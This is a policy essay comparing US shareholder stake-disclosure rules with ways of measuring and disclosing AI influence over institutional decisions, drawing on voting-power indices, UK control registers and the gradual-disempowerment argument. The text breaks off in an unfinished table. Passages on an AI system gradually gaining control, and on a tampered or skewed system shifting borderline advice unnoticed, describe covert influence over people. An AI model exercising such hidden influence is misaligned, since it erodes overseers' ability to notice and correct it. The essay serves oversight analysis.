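# Where the Analogy Between Corporate Control Disclosure and AI Influence Breaks Down

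## How stake-disclosure rules work and why AI influence is compared with them

A stake-disclosure rule is a law that requires an investor to publicly report a shareholding once it passes a set percentage of a company's shares. Most countries with large stock markets have one. The United States adopted its rule in 1968 because control of a company could change hands through ordinary purchases on a stock exchange, with no announcement or vote. Some people worry that as AI systems draft, recommend and decide more inside companies and governments, the people nominally in charge could similarly lose control without deciding to give it up. The corporate rule is therefore a tempting model for a rule on disclosing AI influence, meaning the difference AI systems make to what people and institutions decide, whether by acting, advising or persuading. How well the model fits depends on the details of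 the corporate rule, starting with what a share gives its owner.

### Shares, votes and control

An ordinary share gives its owner a claim on the company's profits and, usually, one vote. Shareholders elect the board of directors, and the board hires and dismisses the managers. Anyone who can reliably win board elections therefore controls the company, including the money the other shareholders put into it.

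An investor with more than half of the votes is certain to win. Where thousands of small owners hold the shares, an investor can win with far fewer, because many of those owners never vote. Reading the papers takes an evening, and one small holding almost never changes the result. Suppose an investor holds a fraction *s* of the votes and always uses them, while a fraction *t* of the other shares is voted. The investor outvotes everyone else combined when *s* > *t*(1 − *s*), or equivalently *s* > *t*/(1 + *t*). This threshold is 50% if all the other shares are voted, and a little under 29% if only 40% of them are. It assumes that every other voter opposes the investor, so an investor with some support needs less. If 60% of the other shares are voted, an investor with 20% needs only about 29% of the other votes cast to get a majority. An investor with 5% needs about 46% of them, so a 5% stake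 is usually a long way from control.

A buyer can build a controlling stake in two main ways. One is to make a public offer to all the shareholders, normally at well above the market price, since they know that control is for sale. The other is to buy small lots on the market over many days, at the going price, from sellers who don't know who is buying. By the time the board notices, the buyer may be too strong to dislodge, and the early sellers will have received nothing extra for the control they collectively gave up.

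### The American rule, step by step

Section 13(d) of the Securities Exchange Act deals with the second route. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, enforces it.

An investor first counts all the shares of a class that they beneficially own, regardless of whose name is on the share register. The US regulation in the eCFR's *Determination of beneficial owner* defines a beneficial owner as anyone who has or shares the power to vote or sell a share, or to direct someone else to do so, through any contract, understanding or relationship. The investor then adds any shares they have a right to acquire within sixty days, for example through an option. Someone who has 4 million of a company's 100 million shares and an option on 2 million new ones counts as holding 6 million out of 102 million, or 5.9%, and must report, although they own only 4%. Investors who act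 together as a group must pool their holdings. Proskauer's *Shorter Filing Deadlines and Expanded Disclosure* explains that cash-settled swaps, which pay out on the share price without giving a vote, generally do not count.

Once the total passes 5% of a class of voting shares, an investor who wants to influence control has five business days to file Schedule 13D. This public form identifies the investor and lists the source of the money, the size of the stake and the investor's plans for it. The investor must amend the form within two business days of any material change.

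The deadline had been ten calendar days since 1968, according to the legal-news site JD Supra. When the SEC (2023) shortened it, the agency's chair, Gary Gensler, called the old deadlines antiquated and argued that in fast markets the public should not have to wait ten days to learn that someone is trying to gain control of a company. The change took effect in February 2024.

Most large shareholders are not seeking control. Index-fund managers such as BlackRock and Vanguard hold more than 5% of many companies because they buy the whole market. Holders without a control purpose may file a shorter form, Schedule 13G, and some of them get much more time to file. The SEC's *Modernization of Beneficial Ownership Reporting* (2023) sorts them into three kinds. Qualified institutional investors are banks, insurers, registered fund managers and similar institutions that hold shares in the ordinary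 course of business. Passive investors are other holders below 20% who certify that they have no control purpose. Exempt investors have made no purchase that triggers section 13(d), most often because they held their shares before the company went public.

| Who files | Form | First report due before the amendments | First report due now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investor seeking influence over control | 13D | 10 calendar days after passing 5% | 5 business days after passing 5% |
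| Passive investor | 13G | 10 calendar days after passing 5% | 5 business days after passing 5% |
| Qualified institutional investor | 13G | 45 days after the end of the year | 45 days after the end of the quarter |
| Qualified institutional investor above 10% | 13G | 10 calendar days after the end of the month | 5 business days after the end of the month |
| Exempt investor | 13G | 45 days after the end of the year | 45 days after the end of the quarter |

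The choice between the forms depends on the investor's purpose, which is much harder to check than a percentage. In July 2004 the hedge fund ESL Investments filed a Schedule 13G for its shares in the retailer Sears, certifying that it did not hold them to influence control. It moved to Schedule 13D on 16 November, the day Sears announced a merger. *A Little Letter, a Big Difference*, an article in the Columbia Law Review, takes this account from a shareholders' complaint. The dates do not prove that the July certification was false, since ESL's intentions could have changed later, but an outsider could not have told when they changed.

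The SEC's staff changed its guidance on who may use the short form in February 2025. *Beyond a Mere Technicality* (Esanu, 2026) explains that the earlier guidance let a fund press for better governance across all its companies and still use the short form. Under the new guidance, a fund loses the short form if it makes its votes for directors conditional on the company adopting a policy it favours. Mark Uyeda, an SEC commissioner, said that planting an idea with management is not enough to lose it. Some investors still cancelled meetings with companies, and Vanguard paused some of its own. A test of purpose therefore burdens even investors with nothing to hide, because they cannot be sure which conversations will count against them.

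### What the rule is for

Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter shows how much disclosing a large stake can move a share price. Musk began buying shares in early 2022 and had passed 5% by March (Barbara Ortutay, Associated Press, *SEC sues Elon Musk alleging he failed to disclose Twitter ownership*). The ten-day deadline for disclosing the stake fell on 24 March, but he did not file (Debevoise, *SEC Charges Elon Musk for Failing to Timely Disclose Beneficial Ownership*, 2025). The SEC (2025) alleged that he bought more than $500 million of additional shares between 25 March and 1 April. On 4 April he filed a Schedule 13G, and the share price jumped by about 27%. The next day he filed a Schedule 13D disclosing a stake of over 9% and a seat on the board (Gibson Dunn, *SEC Lawsuit Against Elon Musk*). He bought the whole company in October.

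The jump in price gives a rough measure of how much the information the sellers lacked was worth. On $500 million of purchases, 27% comes to $135 million, close to the SEC's allegation that Musk underpaid by at least $150 million. The newer, shorter deadline would have made little difference, because Musk missed even the longer one. The shorter deadline, five business days from the same crossing date, would have fallen on 21 March, three days before the longer one, and all the disputed purchases came after both dates.

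The penalty for breaking the rule was also small. The SEC (2026) announced in May that a trust in Musk's name had agreed to pay $1.5 million without admitting or denying the allegations. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Judge approves Musk’s $1.5m SEC Twitter settlement despite ‘red flags’* that a federal judge approved the deal in July despite significant misgivings, and that the penalty is the largest the SEC has ever secured for a breach of this rule alone. It is still only 1% of the alleged saving, so it would hardly deter a buyer who expected to save that much.

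The rule never forbade Musk to buy shares. When the SEC announced the case, it said Congress wanted investors to know when somebody who could change or influence control was accumulating shares, so that they could make informed decisions. Once they know, shareholders can hold out for a better price, the board can negotiate or prepare a defence, and other large holders can nominate their own board candidates. Some countries also require a buyer who passes a higher threshold to bid for all the remaining shares, but the American rule requires only disclosure. Its value depends on people reading the disclosure while they can still act on it.

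### The worry about AI

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that humanity could gradually lose its influence over its own institutions without any AI system seizing power. They say economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well for two reasons. The first is that people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The second is that these institutions need people. Firms need workers and customers with wages to spend, while governments need taxpayers, officials, and soldiers who might refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues think the second reason may well matter more, and that it is easy to overlook because it has never been absent. The closest precedent they offer is the oil state, which is funded by oil revenue rather than taxes and so has less reason to listen to its citizens.

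People would no longer be needed for work that AI does better and more cheaply. Competition gives each firm a reason to delegate more, because a firm that insists on close human review is slower than a rival that does not. Delegation here means handing tasks or decisions to AI systems, with or without human approval afterwards. States are under similar pressure from other states. Firms and workers also stop investing in skills that they expect AI to take over, which makes it easier to delegate more and harder to return to human work.

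Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on institutions to check one another only shifts the burden. If AI takes over paid work, for instance, a government could tax the profits and support its citizens, but they would then depend on a government that no longer depended on them. Kulveit and colleagues also think people might not notice the change, since it could come with strong growth and better public services. Politicians could keep all their formal powers while asking AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law is.

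This argument is about incentives and does not measure how far the process has gone. It also relies on the strong premise that AI will replace human thinking in nearly all kinds of work. If AI mostly makes human workers more productive, as earlier machines did, institutions will still need people and the argument is much weaker. Data could partly settle the disagreement, and Kulveit and colleagues propose economic, cultural and political indicators. The economic ones are AI's share of GDP, counted separately from labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions made primarily by AI, and how much AI systems spend without supervision. The cultural one is the proportion of widely consumed content created by people rather than AI. The political ones include AI's role in legal processes and policy formation, and the complexity of legislation, as a rough guide to whether people can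 still understand it.

These proposals include no figures. Someone would still have to define which decisions are "major" and what "primarily" means when a manager approves a recommendation. Kulveit and colleagues list two further questions as open research problems: how to distinguish AI that helps people from AI that displaces their influence, and at what thresholds that influence becomes critically compromised.

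### The comparison at its strongest

The main text of *Gradual Disempowerment* does not mention shareholdings, but the fraction of decisions made by AI resembles a stake because it is a percentage that can rise gradually without anyone adding it up. A company might let an AI system sort its invoices, then choose between suppliers, then propose the budget. In the end the system effectively sets the budget, since nobody has time to withhold approval. Every step saves money, and the manager responsible could defend each one, much as every seller of Twitter shares in March 2022 could defend selling at the market price. In both cases the danger is the total, which none of the people taking the individual steps can see.

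In both cases, control also seems easier to resist early than late. Shareholders can resist an investor with 6% of the votes but can do very little about one with 51%. A company can take the job of choosing suppliers back from an AI system if it still employs people who know how to do it, but may not be able to if it let them go five years ago. If people wait for visible harm before acting, they will tend to act after the easier remedies are gone. This is perhaps the best reason to want a warning at a fixed level of influence, well before control has passed and before anyone can show damage.

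Disclosure also has practical advantages. Liability under section 13(d) is strict, so the regulator need not show that a late filer meant to deceive. A numerical threshold triggers the duty to report, so the regulator need not prove harm either. The purchase itself stays legal. Allowing the activity but requiring disclosure would suit AI, because much delegation to it is useful and few people would want to ban it. Kulveit and colleagues warn that the more value a restriction sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get around it, and a duty to report sacrifices much less than a prohibition.

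### The parts a disclosure rule needs

The two problems are similar in structure, but the same kind of rule may not work for AI influence, because the corporate rule relies on several things that company law and stock markets already supply.

A disclosure rule needs something to count. A company has a known number of votes, and a percentage of them means the same thing to everyone. For AI influence, regulators would have to choose a unit, decide whether advice belongs in the total, and find a way to measure how much difference the advice makes. The rule also needs a holder with a duty to file. For shares this is the beneficial owner, while for AI influence it might be the developer of a system, the firm that supplies it or the organisation that uses it. Outsiders need a record they can use to check the holder's reports, as they can with share registers and trading records. Finally, the rule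 needs a deadline and a threshold low enough to leave time for a response but high enough that readers can keep up with the reports.

Finally, a disclosure rule has to let someone act on what is disclosed. When a Schedule 13D is filed, shareholders can ask a higher price for their shares and directors can get legal advice. Anyone drafting a rule for AI influence has to say who would read the report and what they could do in response.

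## Choosing what to count

Shares are identical units that add up to 100%, but anyone drafting a rule for AI influence must first choose a unit. Shares are still a useful starting point, because counting them measures power poorly even in a company, and some of the reasons also apply to AI.

### Votes held and power to decide

Suppose three shareholders hold 49%, 49% and 2% of a company, and a resolution needs more than half of the votes. None of them can pass it alone but any two can, so the 2% holder is as useful an ally as either of the others. Leech (2001), in *Shareholder Voting Power and Corporate Governance*, uses this example to explain what most people now call the Banzhaf index, which measures how often a holder's votes turn a losing coalition into a winning one. A coalition here is any set of holders who vote in favour, whether or not they have agreed anything.

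To calculate the index for one holder, list every coalition that the other holders could form, including the empty one. With *n* holders there are 2ⁿ⁻¹ of these. Then count the swings, meaning the coalitions that lose without this holder and win with them, and divide by the total. The 2% holder faces four possible coalitions:

| Others in favour | Their votes | Votes with the 2% holder | Swing? |
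|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0% | 2% | No |
| First 49% holder | 49% | 51% | Yes |
| Second 49% holder | 49% | 51% | Yes |
| Both 49% holders | 98% | 100% | No |

The 2% holder has two swings out of four, so its index is 1/2. For a 49% holder, the other votes can total 0%, 2%, 49% or 51%. Adding 49% changes the result in the middle two cases, so the index is again 1/2. The three indices sum to 3/2. Dividing each by that total gives the normalised Banzhaf index, which assigns each holder one third of the power, although the 49% holders each have almost 25 times as many votes as the 2% holder.

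If one percentage point moves from the smallest holder to one of the large ones, the holdings become 50%, 49% and 1%. The 50% holder then swings three coalitions out of four, and each of the others swings only one. *De Facto Control* (Geronimo, 2017) uses these numbers to criticise Philippine limits on foreign ownership. A foreigner with 1% of the votes would be well under a 20% cap but have an index of 25%, the same as the holder with 49%. Votes can also give their holder no power. *A Priori Voting Power* (Felsenthal and Machover, 2003) points out that Luxembourg's one vote in the Council of Ministers of what is now the European Union could never affect the outcome from 1958 to 1972. The other five members all had even numbers of votes and a proposal needed 12, so no coalition was ever exactly one vote short.

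In large companies, counting shares usually understates the power of the biggest holder. Leech considers a company where one shareholder has 30% and seventy others have 1% each. If the small holders vote independently and at random, the large one can swing 99.9% of votes and each small one about 0.01%. Real share registers from the mid-1980s gave similar results. A 22% stake in the insurer Sun Life had a power index above 99%, because many small holders owned the rest. The retailer Liberty had two shareholders with just over 22% each, and each had an index of only about one half. Power was more concentrated than ownership in every company in an earlier sample, reported in Leech (1988), *The Relationship Between Shareholding Concentration and Shareholder Voting Power in British Companies*.

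The index assumes that each voter is equally likely to vote yes or no, so it measures the power that the voting rules confer and cannot predict any particular vote. Abeltino, Bacaloni and colleagues (2026) write in *Power and Control in Complex Networks* that the standard indices work poorly when companies own shares in one another. According to *Backbone of complex networks of corporations* (2009), ownership is an objective quantity while control can only be estimated, and power indices never became widely accepted for shareholder voting. A legislature therefore has good reason to make investors report holdings and leave the estimates of power to others. Counting shares at least ranks the holders within a company correctly, since the largest is never less powerful than the second largest, as Leech notes in *An Empirical Comparison of the Performance of Classical Power Indices* (2002).

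### Influence that no vote records

Some shareholders have influence that even a perfect voting index would not measure. Aggarwal and Eldar (2026) argue in *Disproportionate Influence* that two kinds of investor increasingly dominate leading American companies while owning far less than half of the shares. Founders who stay on as chief executive rely on their personal reputation or on a class of shares with extra votes. Activist hedge funds with single-digit percentage holdings press boards into major changes. Leech (2002) describes something similar in Britain, where many fund managers with large holdings had a policy of not voting and instead put pressure on management in private, so statistics of votes at company meetings would show little of their power.

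Delaware, the legal home of many large American companies, has moved towards a simple count. A 2025 statute treats shareholders as controlling only if they have at least a third of the voting power or a contractual right to appoint most of the board. In *Rethinking Control in American Corporate Governance*, their summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Aggarwal and Eldar object that the statute leaves out many founders. They want courts to look harder at any decision a board makes under disproportionate influence, and they accept that the results would be less predictable.

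Their test may suit a court, which judges one decision afterwards with evidence from both sides. It would suit a disclosure rule less, because people who must file a report need to know beforehand whether the duty applies to them. A rule for AI influence therefore needs a number. That number should reflect how the advice affects decisions, since an AI system that advises an agency usually has no votes to count.

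### Exercised and latent influence

In *The Concept of Power* (1957), the political scientist Robert Dahl imagines standing on a street corner and commanding drivers to keep to the right. They all do, but nobody would say he has power over them, because American drivers keep to the right anyway. A policeman who turns cars off their usual route does have power. Dahl measures a person's power as the chance that others do something if that person acts, minus the chance that they do it if that person does nothing. If a student has a 1% chance of reading a book over the holidays unprompted, and a 99% chance if the teacher threatens to fail him, the teacher's power over that choice is 0.98.

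Dahl compares what happens to a bill in the US Senate when a senator works for it, does nothing, or works against it. The same comparisons give two measures of AI influence. Exercised influence is the share of decisions that would have been different without the AI's advice. Latent influence is the share that would change if the AI changed its advice, which for a yes-or-no decision means giving the opposite advice.

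Imagine an agency that receives 1,000 applications a year and approves or refuses each one. Officials consult an AI system on 800 of them and follow its advice in 760. Withholding the advice would change 96 outcomes, and reversing it would change 480. Provided that no official ever decides against the advice just to defy it, these numbers sort all the applications into five kinds:

| Kind of application | Number | Changes if the AI gives no advice | Changes if the AI gives the opposite advice |
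|---|---|---|---|
| Officials do not consult the AI | 200 | No | No |
| Officials reject the advice | 40 | No | No |
| Officials follow it, but would decide the same whatever it was | 280 | No | No |
| Officials follow it and would decide the same alone, but would yield to opposite advice | 384 | No | Yes |
| Officials follow it and would decide differently alone | 96 | Yes | Yes |

The "AI share" of the agency's decisions is therefore 80% if the rule counts consultations, 76% if it counts advice followed, 9.6% for exercised influence and 48% for latent influence. A newspaper could correctly report that AI has a part in four fifths of the agency's decisions, and the agency could correctly reply that AI changes fewer than one in ten. If the reporting threshold were 50%, the agency would have to report under the first two counts but not the other two.

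The follow rate, the share of cases in which the decision matches the advice given, looks even more impressive at 95%, or 760 out of 800. But it could be that high with no influence at all, because a system trained on the agency's past decisions may just predict what officials were about to do. Dahl calls this the problem of the chameleon, a senator who guesses how the Senate will vote, votes the same way and so appears to lead it. Felsenthal and Machover make a related point about luck, since even powerless Luxembourg would be on the winning side in half of all possible votes.

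Lionel Penrose, who proposed the Banzhaf index two decades before Banzhaf, removed the luck by doubling the success rate and subtracting one, which correctly gives Luxembourg zero. For the agency's follow rate, this gives 90%, but opposite advice would change only 480 of the 800 decisions, or 60%. The correction fails because it assumes that voters decide independently. Officials and an AI system read the same file and will often agree because the answer is clear.

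The percentage also depends on the denominator. Exercised influence is 9.6% of all applications but 12% of those on which officials consulted the AI. If the agency started recording 1,000 routine renewals as decisions and handled them without AI, its latent influence figure would fall from 48% to 24% with no change in how it treats anyone. A company cannot reduce an investor's stake by changing how it classifies its records. A rule for AI influence would have to define which decisions count before anyone calculates a percentage.

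### The resemblance to an unvoted block of shares

An investor who owns 30% of a company and has never voted has exercised no influence through those shares, but must still report them. The power to vote triggers this duty, because a holder who hasn't voted for years can vote tomorrow. Latent influence is the closest match to this power. Felsenthal and Machover describe the Banzhaf index, before normalisation, as the probability that a voter can reverse the outcome by reversing their vote. Latent influence has the same definition, with "advice" in place of "vote".

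The 384 applications in the fourth row of the table correspond to the silent shares. The officials and the AI currently agree on these applications, so exercised influence leaves them out. But if the supplier released a new version of the model, or somebody tampered with its instructions, the outcomes would change even though the officials were working exactly as before. A report of exercised influence would have shown 9.6% until the day of the change. This is a serious defect in a rule meant to give warning while people can still respond.

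Felsenthal and Machover also show what such power is worth to someone who wants to capture it. Suppose a person will gain £1 million if a proposal passes and lose £1 million if it fails, and knows nothing about how the members will vote. That person should be willing to pay up to £1 million times a member's index to cast that member's vote. By the same reasoning, an applicant to the imaginary agency who had these sums at stake, and thought the AI equally likely to advise either way, should be willing to pay up to £480,000 to dictate its advice, which is far more than a price based on exercised influence.

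The match with shares is imperfect, because a vote counts whatever other people think of it, while advice works only as long as officials trust it. The figure of 480 comes from reversing the advice one case at a time. If the system reversed all 800 recommendations in the same week, officials would soon notice and stop following it, so the total effect would probably be smaller. But they might not notice for years if it gave slightly harsher advice on borderline cases. Latent influence is therefore a better guide to what a selective change could do than to what a sudden, wholesale one would do. It is also harder to estimate than exercised influence, since few agencies would agree to give their officials deliberately wrong advice. Researchers have had to rely on indirect comparisons even to estimate how much voting recommendations move shareholder votes.

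### Why the shares need not sum to 100%

The AI system's and the officials' shares of influence can add up to more than 100%, because both can have influence over the same application. If an official must sign every decision and can refuse to, officials have latent influence over all 1,000 applications, including the 480 over which the AI has latent influence. The AI's share is then 48%, and the officials' share is 100% rather than 52%.

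The simplest example is a payment that needs two people's approval. Whenever the payment goes through, either approver could have stopped it, so each is decisive every time and their shares sum to 200%. Felsenthal and Machover credit the sociologist James Coleman with a measure of this power to prevent action. If an AI system replaces one approver, the system and the remaining human are each decisive for every payment that goes through. A disclosure of "100% AI influence" would then be accurate, but a reader would be wrong to conclude that people had lost control.

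The total can also be too low. Suppose the agency uses two AI systems that always agree, and officials will follow either of them. Withholding one system's advice changes nothing, because the other gives the same advice. Each system therefore has an exercised influence of zero, although withholding both would still change 96 outcomes. An agency could get below any threshold by buying a second system that always agrees with the first.

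When investors split a stake, corporate law treats them as a group and adds up their shares. Adding does not help with the two AI systems, because each scores zero, and it gives wrong answers even for ordinary voting power. In the 1958 Council of Ministers, the separate indices of France, Germany and Belgium sum to 0.8125, but Felsenthal and Machover calculate that the three countries would have had an index of only 0.75 if they had always voted together. A regulator would have to test the two AI systems by withholding or reversing the advice of both at once.

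A disclosure rule that exists because people might lose influence should use a measure that can show such a loss. Any rescaling of the figures to sum to 100% can hide it. When three equal voters decide by majority, each has a Banzhaf index of 1/2. When they need unanimity, each has 1/4, because a vote matters only if the other two are both in favour. Rescaled, each voter's figure is 1/3 under both rules, so it doesn't show that everyone's power has halved. One rescaling method, the Johnston index, divides the credit for a coalition equally among all the members it cannot win without. Abeltino and colleagues consider it a fairer assessment of individual influence, but Felsenthal and Machover find no coherent justification for it.

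### Decisions of unequal weight

Decisions, unlike shares of the same class, are not interchangeable. Dahl observes that persuading 49 undergraduates to support federal aid to education is hardly equivalent to persuading 49 senators. He concludes that there is no valid way to combine the range of things a person can influence, the number of people affected and the change in probabilities into one scale.

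Decisions can be weighted by money when they are all about money. Suppose that 990 of the agency's applications are for £10,000 each and the other ten are for £1 million each, so that all 1,000 add up to £19.9 million. If the 480 applications whose outcomes would change under opposite advice are all small, they account for 24% of the money. If they include the ten large ones, they account for 74%. In both cases, the latent influence is 48% of decisions.

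No such weight exists for comparing a parking permit with a prison sentence, so a rule would do better to require a separate figure for each kind of decision. Dahl's own data support this. He and two colleagues ranked 34 senators by their apparent influence between 1946 and 1954. Eugene Millikin came near the top on tax and economic policy but in the lowest group on foreign policy, and an overall average would have hidden both facts. Separate figures would make the rule longer and leave more room to argue about which category a decision belongs in, but readers could tell whether AI influence was growing in the decisions that matter.

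### Influence through the choice of options

A follow rate requires a recommendation that somebody can follow or reject. Often the AI system makes no recommendation and only decides what people see. Suppose it reads 200 job applications and passes five to a manager, who interviews all five and chooses freely. There is no advice to compare with the decision, and the manager may feel entirely in charge, but the system has already ruled out the other 195 applicants.

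Political theorists have long recognised power of this kind. *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power*, by the political scientist William Riker, describes a view on which influence is essentially the ability to restrict outcomes. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) applies a similar idea to AI in government, using the history of imperial China. Tang emperors began to send urgent military orders through palace eunuchs because the regular civil service was slow. The eunuchs started as messengers but gradually gained authority to speed up some reports and delay others. This let them determine which problems the emperor treated as urgent. Niu argues that AI systems that retrieve documents, summarise evidence and write first drafts are in a comparable position. An official still signs, but approving a polished draft takes less effort than reconstructing the record behind it.

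Niu also finds statistically that, between 2016 and 2024, countries with more capable and more digital administrations had fewer publicly recorded AI failures, after allowing for the growth of their AI sectors. This is consistent with governments absorbing failures before the public hears of them. It is equally consistent with capable governments having fewer failures, so the argument rests mainly on the mechanism and the history.

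Exercised and latent influence can cover the selection of options, but both need more careful definitions. "Without the advice" could mean that the manager reads all 200 applications or that a junior colleague draws up the shortlist, and the answer may differ a great deal. A shortlist also has no opposite, so the nearest equivalent of latent influence is the share of decisions that the system could change by supplying a different list that the manager would accept as reasonable. In the hiring example this share could be close to 100%, because the manager would accept almost any list of five competent candidates and can only choose from that list. The same system would score zero under a rule that counted only explicit recommendations.

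### When a rough count is good enough

A regulator might reply that this precision is unnecessary. Shares are a crude measure of power and the stake-disclosure rule still works, so counting how often people consult an AI or follow its advice could show whether AI influence is rising, even if the level of the count means little. There is a philosophical version of this dispute. Peter Morriss called it a fallacy to reduce power to the resources behind it, and the political scientist Keith Dowding answers that it is not a fallacy if the resources are measured relative to one another.

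Latent influence is the share of decisions on which officials consult the AI, multiplied by the share of those decisions that opposite advice would change. For the agency this is 80% × 60% = 48%. If consultations rise from 40% to 80% of applications and the second share stays at 60%, latent influence doubles from 24% to 48%, and the rough count doubles with it. The reply is therefore right, and the trend reliable, as long as the second share is stable or at least does not fall fast enough to cancel the rise in consultations.

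Now suppose officials consult the AI on 80% of applications throughout, but as experienced staff retire, the share of these decisions that would change if the AI gave the opposite advice grows from 30% to 60%. Latent influence again doubles from 24% to 48%, but the number of consultations stays the same. Kulveit and colleagues worry about a similar process, in which people stop maintaining the skills they would need to disagree. A rough count is therefore most useful while organisations are still adopting AI and least useful once nearly everyone consults it. The same caution applies to the figures AI companies publish on how much work their users delegate.

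A rough count can also put an upper limit on an AI system's direct influence, even without data on trends. If officials consult the system on only 3% of decisions, its recommendations can directly change at most 3% of them, whatever the officials' habits. An organisation with a low count can therefore skip more expensive measurement, provided that the count includes cases in which the system chose the options and that officials are not applying its earlier advice from memory. A high count does not show how much influence the system has, but it can identify organisations where estimating latent influence would be worth the expense.

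## Deciding whether advice counts as control

A rule that counts shares doesn't need to cover advisers who hold none. Much AI influence takes the form of advice, so anyone writing a rule for AI has to decide whether advice counts as control. Under UK company law, for example, a person who owns no shares can still belong on the public register of those who control a company because of how its board or shareholders respond to their advice.

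### A condition with no number

UK companies must generally find out who has significant control over them and report those people to Companies House, the government office that keeps the register. Companies listed on the main stock market follow separate disclosure rules instead. The *Companies Act 2006* sets three conditions that a company can check by counting. A person has significant control if they hold more than 25% of the shares, more than 25% of the votes, or the right to appoint or remove a majority of the board.

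A fourth condition sets no numerical threshold. It covers anyone who has the right to exercise, or actually exercises, "significant influence or control" over the company, and a fifth extends the same idea to trusts and partnerships. Under the government's *Statutory guidance on the meaning of “significant influence or control” over companies* (2026), a person who can direct the company's activities has control, and one who can ensure that the company generally does what they want has significant influence. Neither needs to be seeking any economic benefit.

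A right of this kind counts even if its holder never uses it, much as an unvoted block of shares does. One example is a right to change the business plan or dismiss the chief executive without consulting anyone. Someone with no such right must actually exercise influence, and the guidance describes two ways of doing so through advice:

- The board regularly consults the person on its decisions, and their views influence what it decides.
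- Shareholders who hold most of the votes "always or almost always" follow the person's recommendations on how to vote. The example is a founder who has sold most of their shares but still tells the other shareholders how to vote.

The regular consultation criterion covers more people than shadow directors because it requires only that a person offer views. Shadow directors are outsiders whose instructions the directors are accustomed to follow. The wording about recommendations, read alone, could also describe a successful proxy adviser, a firm that advises investment funds on how to vote their shares and holds none itself.

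"Always or almost always" describes a follow rate, which can overstate or understate influence. The founder may recommend what the shareholders already wanted, like Dahl's chameleon senator. Or the shareholders may ignore the founder on routine matters but follow the founder's advice on every contested merger, which would give the founder a lot of influence and a mediocre follow rate. The wording about consultation is closer to exercised influence, since the person's views must affect decisions, but it doesn't specify how many decisions or by how much.

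The test counts latent influence that comes from a legal right, but an adviser's latent influence usually comes from trust. In the imaginary agency, officials agreed with the AI system on 384 applications but would have followed its advice if it had recommended the opposite. A human adviser in that position would have no right to decide those applications and would not be changing their outcomes, so the test would not count this influence.

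### Excepted roles

Almost every company takes advice from lawyers and accountants, and a register that listed them all would bury the few names worth knowing. The guidance therefore lists excepted roles, which do not amount to significant influence or control on their own. They include:

- professional advisers, such as lawyers, accountants, management consultants and financial advisers
- suppliers, customers and lenders who deal with the company under a commercial agreement
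- employees acting in the course of their employment
- the company's own directors
- regulators and liquidators carrying out their legal functions
- people who make a one-off recommendation to shareholders.

A person can lose the exception if their role differs materially from how people generally understand it, or if it is only one of several opportunities they have to influence the company. The guidance gives the example of a director who also owns intellectual property that the business depends on, and uses this extra power to sway decisions. A lender who only collects interest and enforces the terms of a loan keeps the exception, but may lose it by also choosing the finance director and attending every board meeting. Companies have to consider the combined effect of all a person's relationships with them, so nobody can avoid the register by splitting their influence between several ordinary-looking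 roles.

### Three AI systems put to the test

No AI system can go on the register today. Under *Companies Act 2006, Section 790C*, a person with significant control must be an individual. People on the register must also verify their identity with Companies House, according to *Who is a person of significant control?* (2026) by ICAEW, the accountants' professional body. A company can sometimes be listed as a "legal entity", but *Information about people with significant control* (2016), the relevant part of the Act, limits this term to companies and firms with legal personality.

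In *Corporate Responsibility and Directors’ Duties in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, Andrew Bell (2026), the Chief Justice of New South Wales, similarly concludes that an AI bot cannot be a shadow director under Australian law because it is not a legal person. But he asks why a bot with real influence over a company should escape the law if the law's purpose is to identify those who have such influence. He leaves the question open and notes that it is unclear how anyone would hold the bot to account.

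The alternative is to look for a person or company behind the system. Three examples show how far that gets.

Suppose one of a private company's seven directors gives a general-purpose chatbot the papers before every meeting and asks it how to vote. If the director phoned a retired executive instead, and the executive's views regularly influenced the board's decisions, the executive would probably belong on the register. The chatbot's developer would not, because it supplies a customer under a commercial agreement. It may not know that the customer is a director.

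A chatbot that advises one director on a board of seven may have little effect. But if four directors separately consult the same chatbot, its advice could settle a vote without any of them realising. This is plausible given a March 2025 survey by the UK's Institute of Directors, cited by Bell, in which 62.5% of business leaders used AI in their work, though about half of them only sometimes.

English law deals with directors' reliance on AI through their own duties. Mondaq's *Deploying AI To Assist Board Decision-Making* (2026) explains that directors must exercise independent judgment, and that a director who simply follows an AI model's output risks breaching this duty. Directors can give weight to the output, as they could to an expert's opinion, but must assess it critically. The duty gives them a reason to be careful, but outsiders can't learn from it how much the board relies on AI.

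Bell reports that Lloyds Banking Group announced in April 2026 that it had deployed a boardroom AI tool from the software company Board Intelligence, mainly to help executives prepare for meetings. If a private company went further and had such a tool write every paper its board reads, the tool would have the kind of influence that Niu describes in the Tang palace, because it would select the facts and options that reach the people in charge.

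The supplier would still have an excepted role unless the relationship differed materially from an ordinary supply contract. One can reasonably argue that it does, since suppliers of board software have traditionally stored and circulated papers rather than written them. But this argument weakens as the practice spreads, because once most boards buy drafting tools, people will generally see drafting as part of what such a supplier does. The exception would therefore become harder to lose as this form of influence became more common.

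Another difficulty is that the definition of significant influence refers to what a person wants the company to do. The supplier probably doesn't care whether its customer opens a new factory. But training might accidentally have led its tool to make expansion look slightly more attractive in every paper, and the effect on the company could be large. The case for registration would be stronger if the supplier had tuned the tool to favour its own products, or if it also held 20% of the company's shares and had lent it money.

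An AI agent that can choose suppliers and pay invoices without approval does more than advise. The guidance calls a decision right "absolute" if the holder can decide without reference to anyone else, as this agent can. But the guidance's examples concern large matters, such as the business plan, new borrowing and the choice of chief executive. A purchasing manager who spends £2 million a year within an agreed budget has an excepted role as an employee. The agent does much the same job, and the company can instruct or remove it, as it can the manager.

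The comparison with an employee becomes less convincing as the agent's powers grow. An outsider who could rewrite the business plan and take out loans without asking anyone would have to go on the register, but an agent with the same powers would not. It is far from clear who the beneficial owner of a company run by such an agent would be.

Australian law makes the directors answerable instead. Bell explains that they can delegate their powers to a committee, a director, an employee or any other person, but not to an AI system. Directors who delegate to a person they reasonably believe to be reliable and competent have some protection if that person does something wrong, but directors who hand a decision directly to an AI agent do not. Bell also asks what happens if directors delegate to an employee who then has AI do the task, which may in substance be delegation to AI.

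Parliament could change the definition so that an AI system counted as a person. The likely results are not encouraging:

| AI system | Closest human role | Would it go on the register? |
|---|---|---|
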